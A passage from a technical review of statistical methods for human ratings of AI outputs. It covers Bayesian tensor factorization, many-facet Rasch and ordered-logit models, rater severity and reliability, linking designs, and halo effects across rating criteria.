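*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares these models with three simpler ways to compute uncertainty: the standard confidence interval, a bootstrap that resamples single items, and a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related items. A bootstrap repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data. The comparison covers question-and-answer tests and an agentic test, in which an AI model carries out a task in several steps.

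The standard interval and the item bootstrap ignore the grouping. They gave biased estimates that could lead researchers to see significant differences between AI models where there are none. The group bootstrap accounts for the grouping, but its estimates shifted a lot as the amount of data changed. On the agentic test, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

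Stable estimates can still be inaccurate, though. Shrinkage makes estimates more stable by design, and a prior strong enough to override the data completely would make them perfectly stable. The Bayesian estimates were also less biased on the question-and-answer tests, which is better evidence in their favour.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a paper on leaderboards for AI agents, has the most direct comparison of Bayesian and point-estimate fits. It uses mixed models, which are regressions whose effects share a prior, to estimate how much results vary between agents, underlying AI models and tasks. The Bayesian and point estimates broadly agreed, but the posteriors showed that some of the differences were very uncertain. On SWE-bench, a set of software engineering tasks, the posterior for the variance between agents was strongly skewed, with a mean of 0.27 and a median of 0.19. On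 several benchmarks, the 95% interval for the variance between AI models included zero, so the data were consistent with no difference between the models. The paper recommends Bayesian or nonparametric methods for sparse data, and point estimates only where coverage is dense.

The choice of method had a much larger effect on the estimated interactions between tasks and models, which occur when some models do unusually well or badly on particular tasks. DISCO, a nonparametric method, attributed 40–57% of the variation to these interactions, while the Bayesian models attributed only 1–11%. The paper favours the Bayesian figures and suggests that uneven group sizes may have distorted DISCO's.

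A disagreement like this would matter for AI ratings, because the inner product in a factorization describes interactions. An additive model will predict almost as well as BPTF-MC if interactions between raters and outputs account for only 1% of the variation in scores, but it will miss much of that variation if they account for half.

None of these studies tests BPTF-MC, and no published work seems to compare Bayesian and point-estimate fits of any multi-criteria factorization on people's ratings of AI outputs.

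Such a comparison wouldn't be hard to run. It would take outputs that many people had rated on several criteria, fit each model to two or three evaluations per output, and test it on the rest. The candidates should include the simple average, an additive model, a carefully tuned point-estimate CP model with additive terms, and a Bayesian model with the same terms. A further control could isolate the effect of uncertainty, as in *HSPR* (2026), which estimates the benchmark scores of software agents. It compares its model's errors with and without uncertainty about groups of tasks on the same 133 agent configurations, using bootstrap intervals for the difference.

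Every rater judged every conversation in the DICES safety data, so the data are dense enough for this kind of test. If the additive model predicted as well as the factorizations there, differences in taste between raters would be too small to be worth modelling, or too hard to estimate from two or three ratings.

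## How does a model separate a strict or careless rater from a poor output?

In an additive model, a low score can come from a poor output or a strict rater. But the rater may also have answered carelessly, avoided the ends of the scale, or valued something that most people don't. In the invented example below, four people score the same four outputs.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Agreement with the typical rater |
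|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical rater | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | |
| Strict rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Careless rater | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.53 |
| Rater who stays near the middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.50 |

Adding one point to each of the strict rater's scores makes them match the typical scores. Adding a constant cannot correct the careless rater's scores, which are too high for two outputs and too low for the other two. The rater who stays near the middle gave outputs 1, 2 and 3 the same score, so any difference this rater noticed between them is lost.

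The rater who seems careless may instead be careful and prefer short answers. If outputs 1 and 3 are short and outputs 2 and 4 are long, such a rater could give the same scores. More data would help distinguish the two explanations. A rater who prefers short answers will probably also score the next short output above its typical score, and will give output 1 a similar score if asked to rate it again a week later.

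### What an agreement coefficient measures

The last column of the table is Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement between raters:

$$\alpha_K = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same output. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the data, whichever outputs they belong to. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that scores for the same output are no more alike than scores picked at random. The coefficient works with any number of raters and with missing scores, which is partly why it is popular.

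The strict rater always differs from the typical rater by one point, so $D_o$ is 1. $D_e$ is 2.14, which makes alpha $1 - 1/2.14 = 0.53$. The careless rater also differs by one point every time, sometimes higher and sometimes lower, and alpha happens to be the same. Alpha treats raters as interchangeable, so it can't show whether one of them always scores lower. Someone who saw only 0.53 wouldn't know whether to subtract a constant, retrain a rater or accept that people disagree.

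Agreement coefficients also depend on which outputs people rated. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, analysed scores from 1 to 7 that 15 trained raters gave to summaries of news articles. On factual accuracy, pairs of raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time, yet their weighted kappa, a coefficient similar to alpha, was only 0.50. Most of the scores were 7s, so two raters would often have matched by chance. The same raters might get a higher coefficient on a set with more bad summaries.

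### The many-facet Rasch model

Examiners who mark essays and clinical exams have dealt with strict colleagues for a long time. Their most common statistical tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which gives every output, rater and criterion a position on one scale. Let $P_c$ be the probability that rater $i$ gives output $j$ a score of $c$ on criterion $k$. The model is

$$\ln\frac{P_c}{P_{c-1}} = \theta_j - s_i - \delta_k - \tau_c$$

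The left-hand side is the log-odds of a score over the one just below it, such as a 4 over a 3. $\theta_j$ is the quality of the output, $s_i$ is the severity of the rater, $\delta_k$ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, and the threshold $\tau_c$ is how hard it is to get from $c-1$ to $c$. If a rater is one unit stricter, the odds of every step up the scale fall by a factor of about 2.7.

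Suppose the thresholds for scores of 2 to 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and that quality minus severity minus difficulty is zero. The log-odds of the four steps are then 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Their running totals, starting from 0, are the exponents in the relative weights of the five scores, $e^0, e^{1.5}, e^2, e^{1.5}$ and $e^0$. Dividing each weight by their sum gives probabilities of 5%, 24%, 40%, 24% and 5%, with an average score of 3. A rater who is one unit stricter would give the same output an average of 2.1.

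Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted this model to eight people's ratings of 1,600 AI-written news summaries. The raters, three of them experts, scored coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance from 1 to 5. The model distinguished good summaries from bad ones fairly reliably (0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1), but its predictions of individual scores had an RMSE of 0.89 points.

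Cong and colleagues warn that this error may reflect disagreement between raters or the model's shortcomings, as well as carelessness. One shortcoming is that the model assigns each summary a single quality for all four criteria. If a summary is fluent but false, the model will underpredict its fluency scores and overpredict its consistency scores, even if all eight raters agree about both.

Adjusting for severity can change which AI system ranks highest, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed data covering 19 sources of summaries, including human writers and several AI models. T5 had the best average among the AI systems before the Rasch adjustment. After it, two models trained with human feedback moved above both T5 and the human writers.

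However, they fitted the Rasch model separately to each source because they couldn't estimate a joint version. Each fit has its own zero point, so the results aren't on a common scale. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of any article they worked on, so a strict rater should have lowered every source's average by a similar amount. Severity alone therefore seems unlikely to have reordered the sources so much. The study's description of itself as a proof of concept seems right.

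### Careless raters and narrow scales

The basic Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent and use the scale in the same way. Uto and Aramaki (2024), in *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring*, describe a generalized version that drops both assumptions. Leaving out differences between criteria in how well they separate good work from bad, it is

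$$\ln\frac{P_c}{P_{c-1}} = \kappa_i\left(\theta_j - s_i - \delta_k - \tau_{ic}\right)$$

The new number $\kappa_i$ is the rater's consistency. With the thresholds from the example, a rater with a consistency of 1 gives average scores of 3.9 and 2.1 to two outputs that are one unit above and one unit below the middle. A rater with a consistency of 0.25 gives them average scores of 3.4 and 2.6, so this rater's scores contain less information about which output is better. A rater with a consistency of zero picks all five scores equally often, whatever the output.

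The thresholds $\tau_{ic}$ now also depend on the rater. If a rater's thresholds are twice as far apart as in the example, the share of 1s and 5s for a middling output falls from 11% to 2%. Widely spaced thresholds therefore indicate a rater who stays near the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish are inconsistent about the direction of this relation, but their measure, the standard deviation of the thresholds, does increase when a rater favours the middle. One of their 15 raters was stricter than most and also used the middle of the scale unusually often. An agreement coefficient would have combined these two tendencies into a single low number.

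Thresholds can also reveal a badly designed scale, even when raters agree well. In *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), nine AI models rated social media comments for hate speech. The models agreed fairly well on a question about violence (alpha = 0.758), but the thresholds for that question were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one answer option is never the most likely one.

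*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) also allows for a rater who is strict about one particular subject on all criteria at once, for fatigue, and for the influence of whatever the rater scored just before. These effects are plausible for people who read AI outputs for hours. But each one adds unknowns, and one participant's ratings of four stories are too few to estimate many of them. With data this sparse, priors that pull each rater's consistency and thresholds towards the group's are essential.

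### Why the ends of the scale need care

BPTF-MC models scores as continuous and unbounded because it uses Gaussian noise. If the model predicts 4.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, about a third of the predicted probability lies above 5, the maximum score.

An ordered-logit likelihood avoids this. It assumes that the rater has an unobserved, continuous impression of the output, and that cutpoints $t_2 < t_3 < t_4 < t_5$ divide the impressions into scores. If $\eta$ is the centre of the impression and the noise around it follows a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails, then

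$$P(y \geq c) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\eta - t_c)}}, \qquad P(y=c) = P(y\geq c) - P(y \geq c+1)$$

With cutpoints at −3, −1, 1 and 3 and an impression centred on 1, the chance of at least a 4 is 50% and the chance of a 5 is 12%. The chance of exactly a 4 is therefore 38%, so a score of 4 would contribute a factor of 0.38 to the likelihood. The Rasch model is similar but compares neighbouring scores instead of dividing the scale at each cutpoint. Both models give probabilities only to scores on the scale, and neither requires the step from 2 to 3 to be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

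The limits of the scale also change what severity looks like. The next table uses the Rasch thresholds from the earlier example.

| Quality minus severity and difficulty | Average score | Standard deviation | Drop in average if the rater is one unit stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 4.48 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 4.79 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

The same strictness lowers a middling output's score by 0.87 points and an excellent one's by only 0.31. A Gaussian model with one severity term per rater subtracts the same amount from every score, so the strict rater will appear to have a special liking for the best outputs. If the model has latent factors, one of them may fit this apparent preference. The model will also overstate the noise in scores near the top, where raters have little room to differ.

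This matters for AI outputs because good models get many top scores. For outputs near the middle of the scale, the Gaussian model is a reasonable approximation and is faster to fit. An analyst can keep most of the Gibbs sampler by assuming normal noise in the impressions, which gives an ordered probit model. Each pass starts by drawing an impression for every score from the part of the normal distribution between that score's cutpoints. The sampler applies the formulas for the factors to these impressions instead of the raw scores, and uses an extra step to update the cutpoints.

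### Confusion matrices for categories

Some ratings are labels with no order, such as "refusal", "answer" and "evasion". Dawid and Skene proposed the standard model for such labels in 1979, and *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) traces it to combining doctors' diagnoses. The model assumes that every item has one true label. Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table that shows, for each true label, how often that rater gives each possible label. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains, the model also assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is known.

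Suppose 20% of responses are harmful. Rater P flags 90% of the harmful ones but also 30% of the harmless ones, while Q flags 60% and 5%. If only P flags a response, the probability that it is harmful is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9 \times 0.4}{0.2\times 0.9\times 0.4 + 0.8\times 0.3\times 0.95} = 0.24$$

If only Q flags it, the probability is 0.30, and if both do, it is 0.90. A flag from P is less informative because P is strict, just as a low score from a severe rater is less informative. In practice nobody knows the matrices in advance, so an algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the matrices.

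This model suits scores from 1 to 5 poorly because it ignores their order and needs 20 free numbers for each rater. For the 115 participants in the short-story study, it would have to estimate 2,300 numbers on each criterion from 441 scores. *TrueLabel + Confusions* (2012) describes overfitting as a drawback of the model. One remedy is to put a prior on the matrices. *Truth Inference at Scale* attributes this approach to Kim and Ghahramani, who fitted their version by Gibbs sampling. GLAD is a simpler alternative with one ability per rater and one difficulty per item. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) notes that GLAD assumes symmetric errors, so it can't describe someone like P, who raises many false alarms but misses little.

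### Adding rater effects to a factorization

Rasch models have no factors for taste, and BPTF-MC has no separate terms for severity or reliability. Both kinds of term fit in one model:

$$y_{ijk} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(\mu - s_i + b_j + c_k + \sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{ir}v_{jr}m_{kr},\; \alpha_i^{-1}\right)$$

The additive terms are now the rater's severity $s_i$, the output's general quality $b_j$ and the criterion's usual level $c_k$, so the factors describe taste. Each rater also has their own noise precision $\alpha_i$, which measures how closely their scores follow the rest of the model. If many scores are at the top of the scale, the same sum can be used in an ordered-logit likelihood.

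BPTF-MC uses a single noise precision, which implies that all raters are equally reliable. If each rater has a separate precision, a score from someone whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points counts nine times as much towards the estimate of an output's quality as a score from someone whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

Precisions need priors too, to keep the model from disregarding a rater after a few unusual scores. Suppose the prior is worth ten scores with a typical error of one point. A rater whose first four scores have an average squared error of 3 then gets a precision of 0.64, although those scores alone would suggest 0.33. After 100 scores with the same average squared error, the estimate is 0.35.

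In the first section's example, P scored outputs A and C while Q scored B and C. With a standard deviation of one point for both severity and noise, shrinkage halved the estimated severity gap, leaving A and B tied. The difference between A and B has a variance of 3, made up of 1 for the noise in A's score, 1 for the noise in B's and 1 for the remaining uncertainty about the severity gap. Its standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73 points.

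Suppose that Q is known to be careless, with a noise standard deviation of 2 points instead of 1. The estimate then moves to 0.4 points in B's favour, even though B's only score came from Q. Q's high score for C is now more likely to be an accident and less likely to be a sign of generosity, so the model subtracts less from Q's score for B. The estimate's standard deviation also rises to 2.5 points, so this is hardly evidence that B is better. Finding out whether Q is careless isn't possible from these four scores and would take many more of Q's scores.

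### Linking raters through shared outputs

Output C was the only one that both P and Q scored. If they had ten outputs in common and Q scored them two points higher on average, the estimated lead of A over B would be 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. Adding more shared outputs could not bring the standard deviation below 1.41, because A and B would still have only one score each.

Which raters share items matters, as well as how many items they share. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, a study of how people respond to dance tracks, arranged 99 raters in a ring. Each rater scored four musical samples, sharing two with the previous rater and two with the next. This connects everyone, but raters on opposite sides of the ring are about 49 links apart. If ratings had noise of one point and the model had no prior on severity, the estimated difference in severity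 between those raters would have a standard deviation of about 5 points on each question.

If every rater instead scored the same two samples and two that no one else scored, the estimated gap in severity between any two raters would have a standard deviation of only 1 point. The workload would be the same and the study would cover 200 samples instead of 198, but most samples would have one score instead of two. A prior on severity would narrow the intervals in the ring design, but much of that precision would come from the prior rather than the scores.

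A study of medical exams found that two shared items may still be too few. Yeates, McCray and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, used data from 113 students marked by eight separate groups of examiners. Most examiners had also scored four videos of students doing the task they examined. The researchers used these videos to adjust the students' marks for differences between the groups, then repeated the analysis with fewer videos. The adjustments based on three, two and one videos had median correlations of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.52 with those based on all four.

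These correlations overstate the reliability of the smaller sets, because each set is compared with a result that includes the same videos. Adjustments from two non-overlapping pairs of videos had a median correlation of only 0.58, which suggests a reliability of roughly 0.73 for all four together under the Spearman-Brown formula. The choice of video also mattered, since one video alone gave a correlation of 0.91 and another gave 0.36. The AI outputs shared among raters should therefore be varied, in case raters differ over some of them for reasons unrelated to severity.

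Two tests must share more raters and tasks for their results to be comparable when there are more examinees or more missing scores. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* (Uto, 2020) uses simulations to estimate how many. With 100 examinees and 80% of the scores missing, the tests needed about six shared raters and tasks in total. With 1,000 examinees they needed about 10, or 12 if 90% of the scores were missing. In AI evaluation, the tests would be two rounds of rating and the tasks would be prompts. AI ratings are often 98% missing, so the two rounds would probably need to share more raters and prompts than these numbers suggest.

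A connected set of ratings can split into unconnected groups when an analyst selects only part of it. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency* examined 142,030 marks from a British exam for doctors and found that they were all connected, but the marks from one pair of exam sittings split into 19 groups with no links between them. Anyone who analyses AI ratings by month or by language should check for this first. A computer can do so by linking each rater to each output they scored and counting the separate clusters.

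Shared outputs are most useful when they are spread across the whole rating period, because raters can become stricter or more lenient over time. Uto (2022) models this drift in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, but it can't be detected from shared outputs that everyone scores on the first day.

### Disagreement as error or as information

A model that estimates each rater's reliability can treat a minority view as carelessness. Suppose ten people rate a joke about religion. Eight give it a 4 and two give it a 1, so the average is 3.4. The two have scored similar jokes low before, and a model without factors for taste has counted those scores as noise. If it estimates their noise at 1.5 points and everyone else's at 0.5, the weighted average is 3.9. The two low scores barely affect the estimate, and the model will report less uncertainty than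 if it had weighted everyone equally.

The Dawid-Skene model has the same weakness because it assumes each item has one true label. If most people call the joke harmless, the model estimates that the two dissenters often "mislabel" harmless jokes and gives their later labels less weight. Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues object to treating disagreement as error. Their Bayesian model with several latent traits follows the "perspectivist" approach, which aims to represent different viewpoints instead of reducing them to a consensus.

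Factors for taste can keep a factorization from treating a minority's scores as noise. If the two dissenters dislike the same jokes, a factor can predict their low scores, so the dissenters keep a high precision. The average of the predictions over all ten raters then stays near 3.4. Careless raters' errors still count as noise, because they don't follow a pattern that a factor could learn.

But this protection depends on having enough data. When a small group has given few scores, the prior shrinks its factors towards those of the majority, and its disagreement ends up in the noise term. BPTF-MC shrinks these factors too, but its fixed precision has the accidental advantage that it can't single out dissenters as unreliable. Groups with the fewest raters are most at risk, so it helps to recruit more raters from them. It also helps to ask some raters to score a few outputs twice, because people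 who repeat their unusual scores are probably not careless. None of this helps if the publisher has already removed the dissenting scores, as happened with *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

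## Do raters judge each criterion separately?

People who rate AI outputs often score several criteria in one sitting. BPTF-MC assumes that the errors in those scores are independent, even with added terms for severity and reliability. This assumption fails if a rater's opinion on one criterion affects their scores on the others.

### Two reasons why criteria move together

Suppose outputs with high helpfulness scores also tend to get high honesty scores. The outputs may really be good on both, perhaps because a more capable model wrote them. Or the correlation may come from the halo effect, as when a rater who enjoys fluent prose gives it a high score for accuracy without checking any facts.

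Leaving severity aside, a score has three parts:

$$y_{ijk} = \theta_{jk} + h_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

As before, $\theta_{jk}$ is the score a population would give output $j$ on criterion $k$. The impression $h_{ij}$ is how much more rater $i$ likes the output than the average person does, and it affects every criterion equally. The last part, $e_{ijk}$, is separate error. For two criteria $k$ and $l$, the covariances are

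$$\text{same rater: } \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_{jk},\theta_{jl}) + \operatorname{Var}(h_{ij}) \qquad\qquad \text{different raters: } \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_{jk},\theta_{jl})$$

A low-rank model can use both terms. If P gave an output a high score for helpfulness but didn't rate its honesty, real quality and halo are both reasons to expect a high honesty score from P. The reason doesn't matter for predicting P's missing score, but it matters for estimating how honest the output is, because a halo is not evidence of honesty.

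The correlation between one rater's scores can't separate the two reasons, but agreement between raters can help. *RankME* (2018) describes an experiment on sentences that three language systems generated from structured information. For 100 outputs from each system, three crowdworkers rated informativeness, naturalness and overall quality, either all together or in separate tasks. These were the correlations on a six-point scale:

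| | Rated together | Rated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness and quality | 0.54 | −0.01 |
| Informativeness and quality | 0.00 | 0.54 |

The two correlations of 0.54 probably have different causes. When workers rated everything together, they hardly agreed about naturalness or quality. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently different people score the same outputs, was 0.07 for naturalness and 0.02 for quality. Properties of the outputs that raters agree about can produce a correlation of at most $\sqrt{0.07 \times 0.02}$, or about 0.04. The rest must have come from the raters, through either halo or lenient workers giving high scores for both.

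In the separate tasks, the intraclass correlations were 0.78 for informativeness and 0.41 for quality, so real differences between the sentences could produce a correlation of up to about 0.57, enough to account for all of the observed correlation. These figures are rough because each output had only three ratings. The separate naturalness task also hid the information that the sentence was supposed to convey. But a factorization fitted to either set of ratings would show that the two criteria are correlated.

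Another approach is to fit a model of quality and severity, subtract its predictions, and see whether a rater's leftover errors on different criteria are correlated. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, did this for student essays scored by trained people on several traits. The raw scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74, which Sunkavalli attributes mainly to real ability. For the human raters, the leftover correlations were 0.00 to 0.26 when the model was fitted only to their scores and 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included AI raters. With only two human raters, an essay's estimated quality depends heavily on their impressions, so the first model may have counted some of the halo as quality and subtracted it. Sunkavalli concludes that comparing halo between studies is meaningless if they use different scoring tasks or fit the model to different groups of raters.

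### Scoring criteria together or one at a time

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, tested the halo effect by having crowdworkers rate criteria either separately or together. Some crowdworkers wrote restaurant reviews and personal profiles for job applications, and others rated these texts from 1 to 5 on coherence, organization, writing style, readability and overall quality. A worker scored one criterion for 2 cents in the separate tasks and all five for 5 cents in the joint task.

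| | Reviews | Profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 50 | 36 |
| Workers | 549 | 589 |
| Workers who did both kinds of task | 137 | 262 |
| Ratings per text and criterion, separate / joint | 100 / 74 | 100 / 100 |
| Variance between a worker's scores for one text, separate / joint | 0.538 / 0.338 | 0.558 / 0.404 |
| Standard deviation of a worker's average for a text, separate / joint | 0.850 / 0.905 | 0.900 / 0.957 |

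Scoring the criteria together reduced the variance between their scores by 37% for reviews and 28% for profiles. The average scores hardly changed, so workers did not just become more generous. Workers' average scores for a text also varied slightly more in the joint task, as they would if one overall impression affected all five scores, because averaging would not cancel it out.

The experiment probably detected a real halo effect, but its size is uncertain. The variance for the separate tasks comes only from workers who rated a text on more than one criterion, and Ito and Kashima published these tasks on different days. If a worker was in a stricter mood on the second day, that alone would make their scores differ between criteria. The joint task also paid half as much per score, which may have encouraged some workers to click the same number five times without forming much of an impression.

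The order of the tasks is also unclear, because Ito and Kashima write in one place that they published the joint tasks after all the separate ones, and in another that they published them first. Many workers did both, so the order could matter. If the joint tasks came first, workers may have kept thinking about all five criteria during the separate tasks, and the experiment would understate the halo effect. The statistical tests treat thousands of evaluations as independent, although only a few hundred people produced them, so the reported p-values are too small. The effect's appearance in both datasets is stronger evidence than the p-values.

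### The cost of ignoring an impression

Suppose one rater scores an output on five criteria, and the errors have a shared variance of 1 from the rater's impression and a separate variance of 1 on each criterion. The separate errors partly cancel in the average of the five scores, but the impression doesn't, so the average has an error variance of

$$1 + \frac{1}{5} = 1.2$$

If five scores each have a variance of 2, a model that assumes they are independent calculates the variance of their mean as $2/5 = 0.4$. The true variance is 1.2, so the five scores carry as much information as $2/1.2$, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding criteria could not raise this number above 2, but two more raters who scored the same five criteria would bring the true variance down to 0.4.

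With a variance of 0.4, the model's 95% interval for the average would contain the true value only about 74% of the time. For the difference between two criteria, the model overstates the error. Subtracting one of a rater's scores from another cancels the impression, so the true error variance is 2, while the model assumes 4. A model that ignores halo therefore understates the uncertainty about whether one output is better than another overall, and overstates the uncertainty about whether an output is more helpful than honest.

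The estimates themselves also change. Suppose three raters score an output on all five criteria, with the same errors as before. Suppose also that general quality varies across outputs with a variance of 1, and that each criterion varies around an output's general quality with the same variance. The best estimate then shrinks the output's average and the differences between its criteria by the same proportion, but a model that assumes independent errors shrinks the average too little and the differences too much.

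| | Share of the average kept | Share of the differences kept |
|---|---|---|
| Model that assumes independent errors | 90% | 60% |
| Model that includes the impression | 75% | 75% |

If the output's average is 1 point above the usual level and its honesty score is 1.2 points below that average, its raw honesty score is 0.2 points below the usual level. The model with an impression estimates honesty at $0.75 - 0.9 = -0.15$. The model without one estimates it at $0.9 - 0.72 = +0.18$, so the output appears slightly more honest than usual even though its raw honesty score is below the usual level. Ignoring the halo effect pulls the honesty estimate towards the other criteria, which adds to the halo already in the ratings.

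### Adding the impression to the model

Ito and Kashima start from a baseline in which each score depends on the text's general quality $t_j$, its departure $q_{jk}$ on a criterion, the worker's leniency $a_i$ and the criterion's usual level $c_k$:

$$y_{ijk} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(t_j + q_{jk} + a_i + c_k,\; r_{jk} + w_{ik}\right)$$

The noise variance has one part for the text and one for the worker, both of which can differ between criteria. Their full model adds an impression for each pair of worker and text, and makes the noise variance the same for all criteria. It is equivalent to

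$$y_{ijk} \sim \mathcal{N}\left(t_j + q_{jk} + a_i + c_k + h_{ij},\; r_j + w_i\right), \qquad h_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

They also tested each change on its own. They fitted the models to joint ratings from five to ten workers and measured the rank correlation between the estimated qualities and the averages of the 100 separate ratings. The full model raised the correlation for the overall quality of reviews from 0.158 to 0.519 with six workers, but lowered the correlation for writing style from 0.516 to 0.332 with five.

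The next table averages their published results over the six numbers of workers and, in the "criteria" columns, over the five criteria.

| Model | Reviews: general quality | Reviews: criteria | Profiles: general quality | Profiles: criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Equal noise for all criteria | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Impression | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
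| Both changes | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Adding the impression helped a lot on reviews and made little difference on profiles. The model with both changes was the best at estimating general quality, but for single criteria it did worse than the model with only the impression on both datasets, and worse than the baseline on profiles. An analyst who wants separate estimates for helpfulness and honesty should probably add the impression and let the noise differ between criteria.

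Individual results in this experiment are unreliable. The baseline's correlation for the general quality of reviews was 0.641 with seven workers and 0.314 with ten, although adding workers should raise it. For coherence, it was 0.078 with ten workers. The average score from ten people should correlate much more strongly with the average from a hundred, so the fitting algorithm may have stopped at poor solutions. Ito and Kashima used MAP estimation from 20 starting points and reported only the mean correlation. They didn't sample from the posterior, so the experiment doesn't test whether averaging over the posterior would help.

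They also left out the simple average of the joint ratings. Every sampled worker had rated every text, so severity couldn't distort that average, and it might have beaten all four models. The workers came from pools of 19 people for reviews and 23 for profiles. Those are also the numbers of people who completed every task in both conditions, so these workers probably also supplied some of the "true" ratings.

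BPTF-MC can't represent impressions well with a few factors, because each pair of rater and output has its own value. The factors can learn that a rater likes detailed answers, but not that this rater happened to like one particular answer. An analyst can instead add $h_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\tau^2)$ to the model with severity and taste. The Gibbs sampler then needs one more draw for each evaluation. If the rater scored $n$ criteria, the noise variance is $\sigma^2$, and the average error without the impression is $\bar{e}$, the draw comes from a normal distribution with

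$$\text{mean} = \frac{n\tau^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\bar{e}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\tau^2\sigma^2}{n\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\tau^2 = \sigma^2 = 1$ and five criteria, the model attributes five-sixths of the average error to the impression. Estimating $\tau^2$ is better than fixing it at 1 as Ito and Kashima did, because the strength of the halo effect differs between rating tasks. Only evaluations with at least two criteria help estimate $\tau^2$, because the model can't separate an impression from noise in a single score.

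Wang and Wang's BPMR is more flexible because it estimates a separate covariance for every pair of criteria. It could find, for example, that errors in fluency and helpfulness are more closely related than errors in fluency and honesty. But with five criteria, it has to estimate 15 variances and covariances, while the impression model needs only $\tau^2$ and $\sigma^2$ if the noise is equal across criteria.

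### Correlated criteria in ratings of AI outputs

Raters usually distinguish between criteria despite the halo effect. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) compares human ratings from several text-generation tasks and reports correlations below 0.5 for most pairs of criteria. The highest was 0.76, between how interesting and how enjoyable people found dialogue. Earlier research had found a correlation of 0.69 between the fluency and adequacy of translations.

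More recent studies also find some separation. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026), crowdworkers rated machine translations and automatic summaries on pairs of opposite adjectives. A factor analysis found four dimensions of quality for each type of text. The researchers allowed the dimensions to correlate. They also removed some adjective pairs during the analysis, which may have made the dimensions look more distinct.

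*Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) reports positive correlations between several criteria in human ratings of 200 pieces of AI-written feedback for students. Two criteria, one for whether the feedback contradicts the student's work or other input and one for whether it contradicts facts, were so closely related that they loaded on the same factor. The correlations don't show whether these two criteria measure much the same fault or whether one false statement lowered both scores.

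*LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) tentatively suggests that people who scored essays on nine criteria in sequence judged each criterion independently. The evidence is how closely assessors agreed on the scores for each criterion, which doesn't directly test for a halo effect. The essays were also written by people rather than AI.

The clearest evidence of halo in ratings of AI outputs comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), in which crowdworkers marked ten types of error. As an attention check, some outputs answered a different prompt from the one shown. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as less relevant, but they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, which don't depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people decided a response was bad and then expected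 it to contain errors.

In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make AI models sound hesitant or assertive. They then checked a subset of the outputs for errors themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers underestimated the rates of factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt by 5 to 8 percentage points when the outputs were hesitant and by 17 to 22 points when they were assertive. This assumes that the researchers were right, and they acknowledge that their own labels weren't strictly unbiased.

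A halo shared by most raters is harder to correct than one person's passing impression. One group rated the outputs for assertiveness and another rated their overall quality, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.68. Assertive outputs may really be better, but if a confident tone impresses nearly everyone, its effect is part of $\theta_{jk}$, the population's average score, and also appears in the covariance between different raters. A model with an impression term treats that covariance as real quality, and collecting more ratings reduces the uncertainty of the estimate without removing the bias.

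Overall impressions can also be poor guides to accuracy. *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) analysed which of two AI responses people chose in about 5,200 real conversations. With everything else equal, people preferred the response with fewer severe errors 63% of the time, but the one with fewer minor errors only 49% of the time, which is no better than chance. They also disliked responses that admitted the model's limits. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the errors and other properties, so mistakes in its labels may have weakened the apparent effect of errors. But if people's impressions are this insensitive to errors, a halo effect will make their accuracy scores less informative.

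### Separate tasks, shuffled criteria or a better model?

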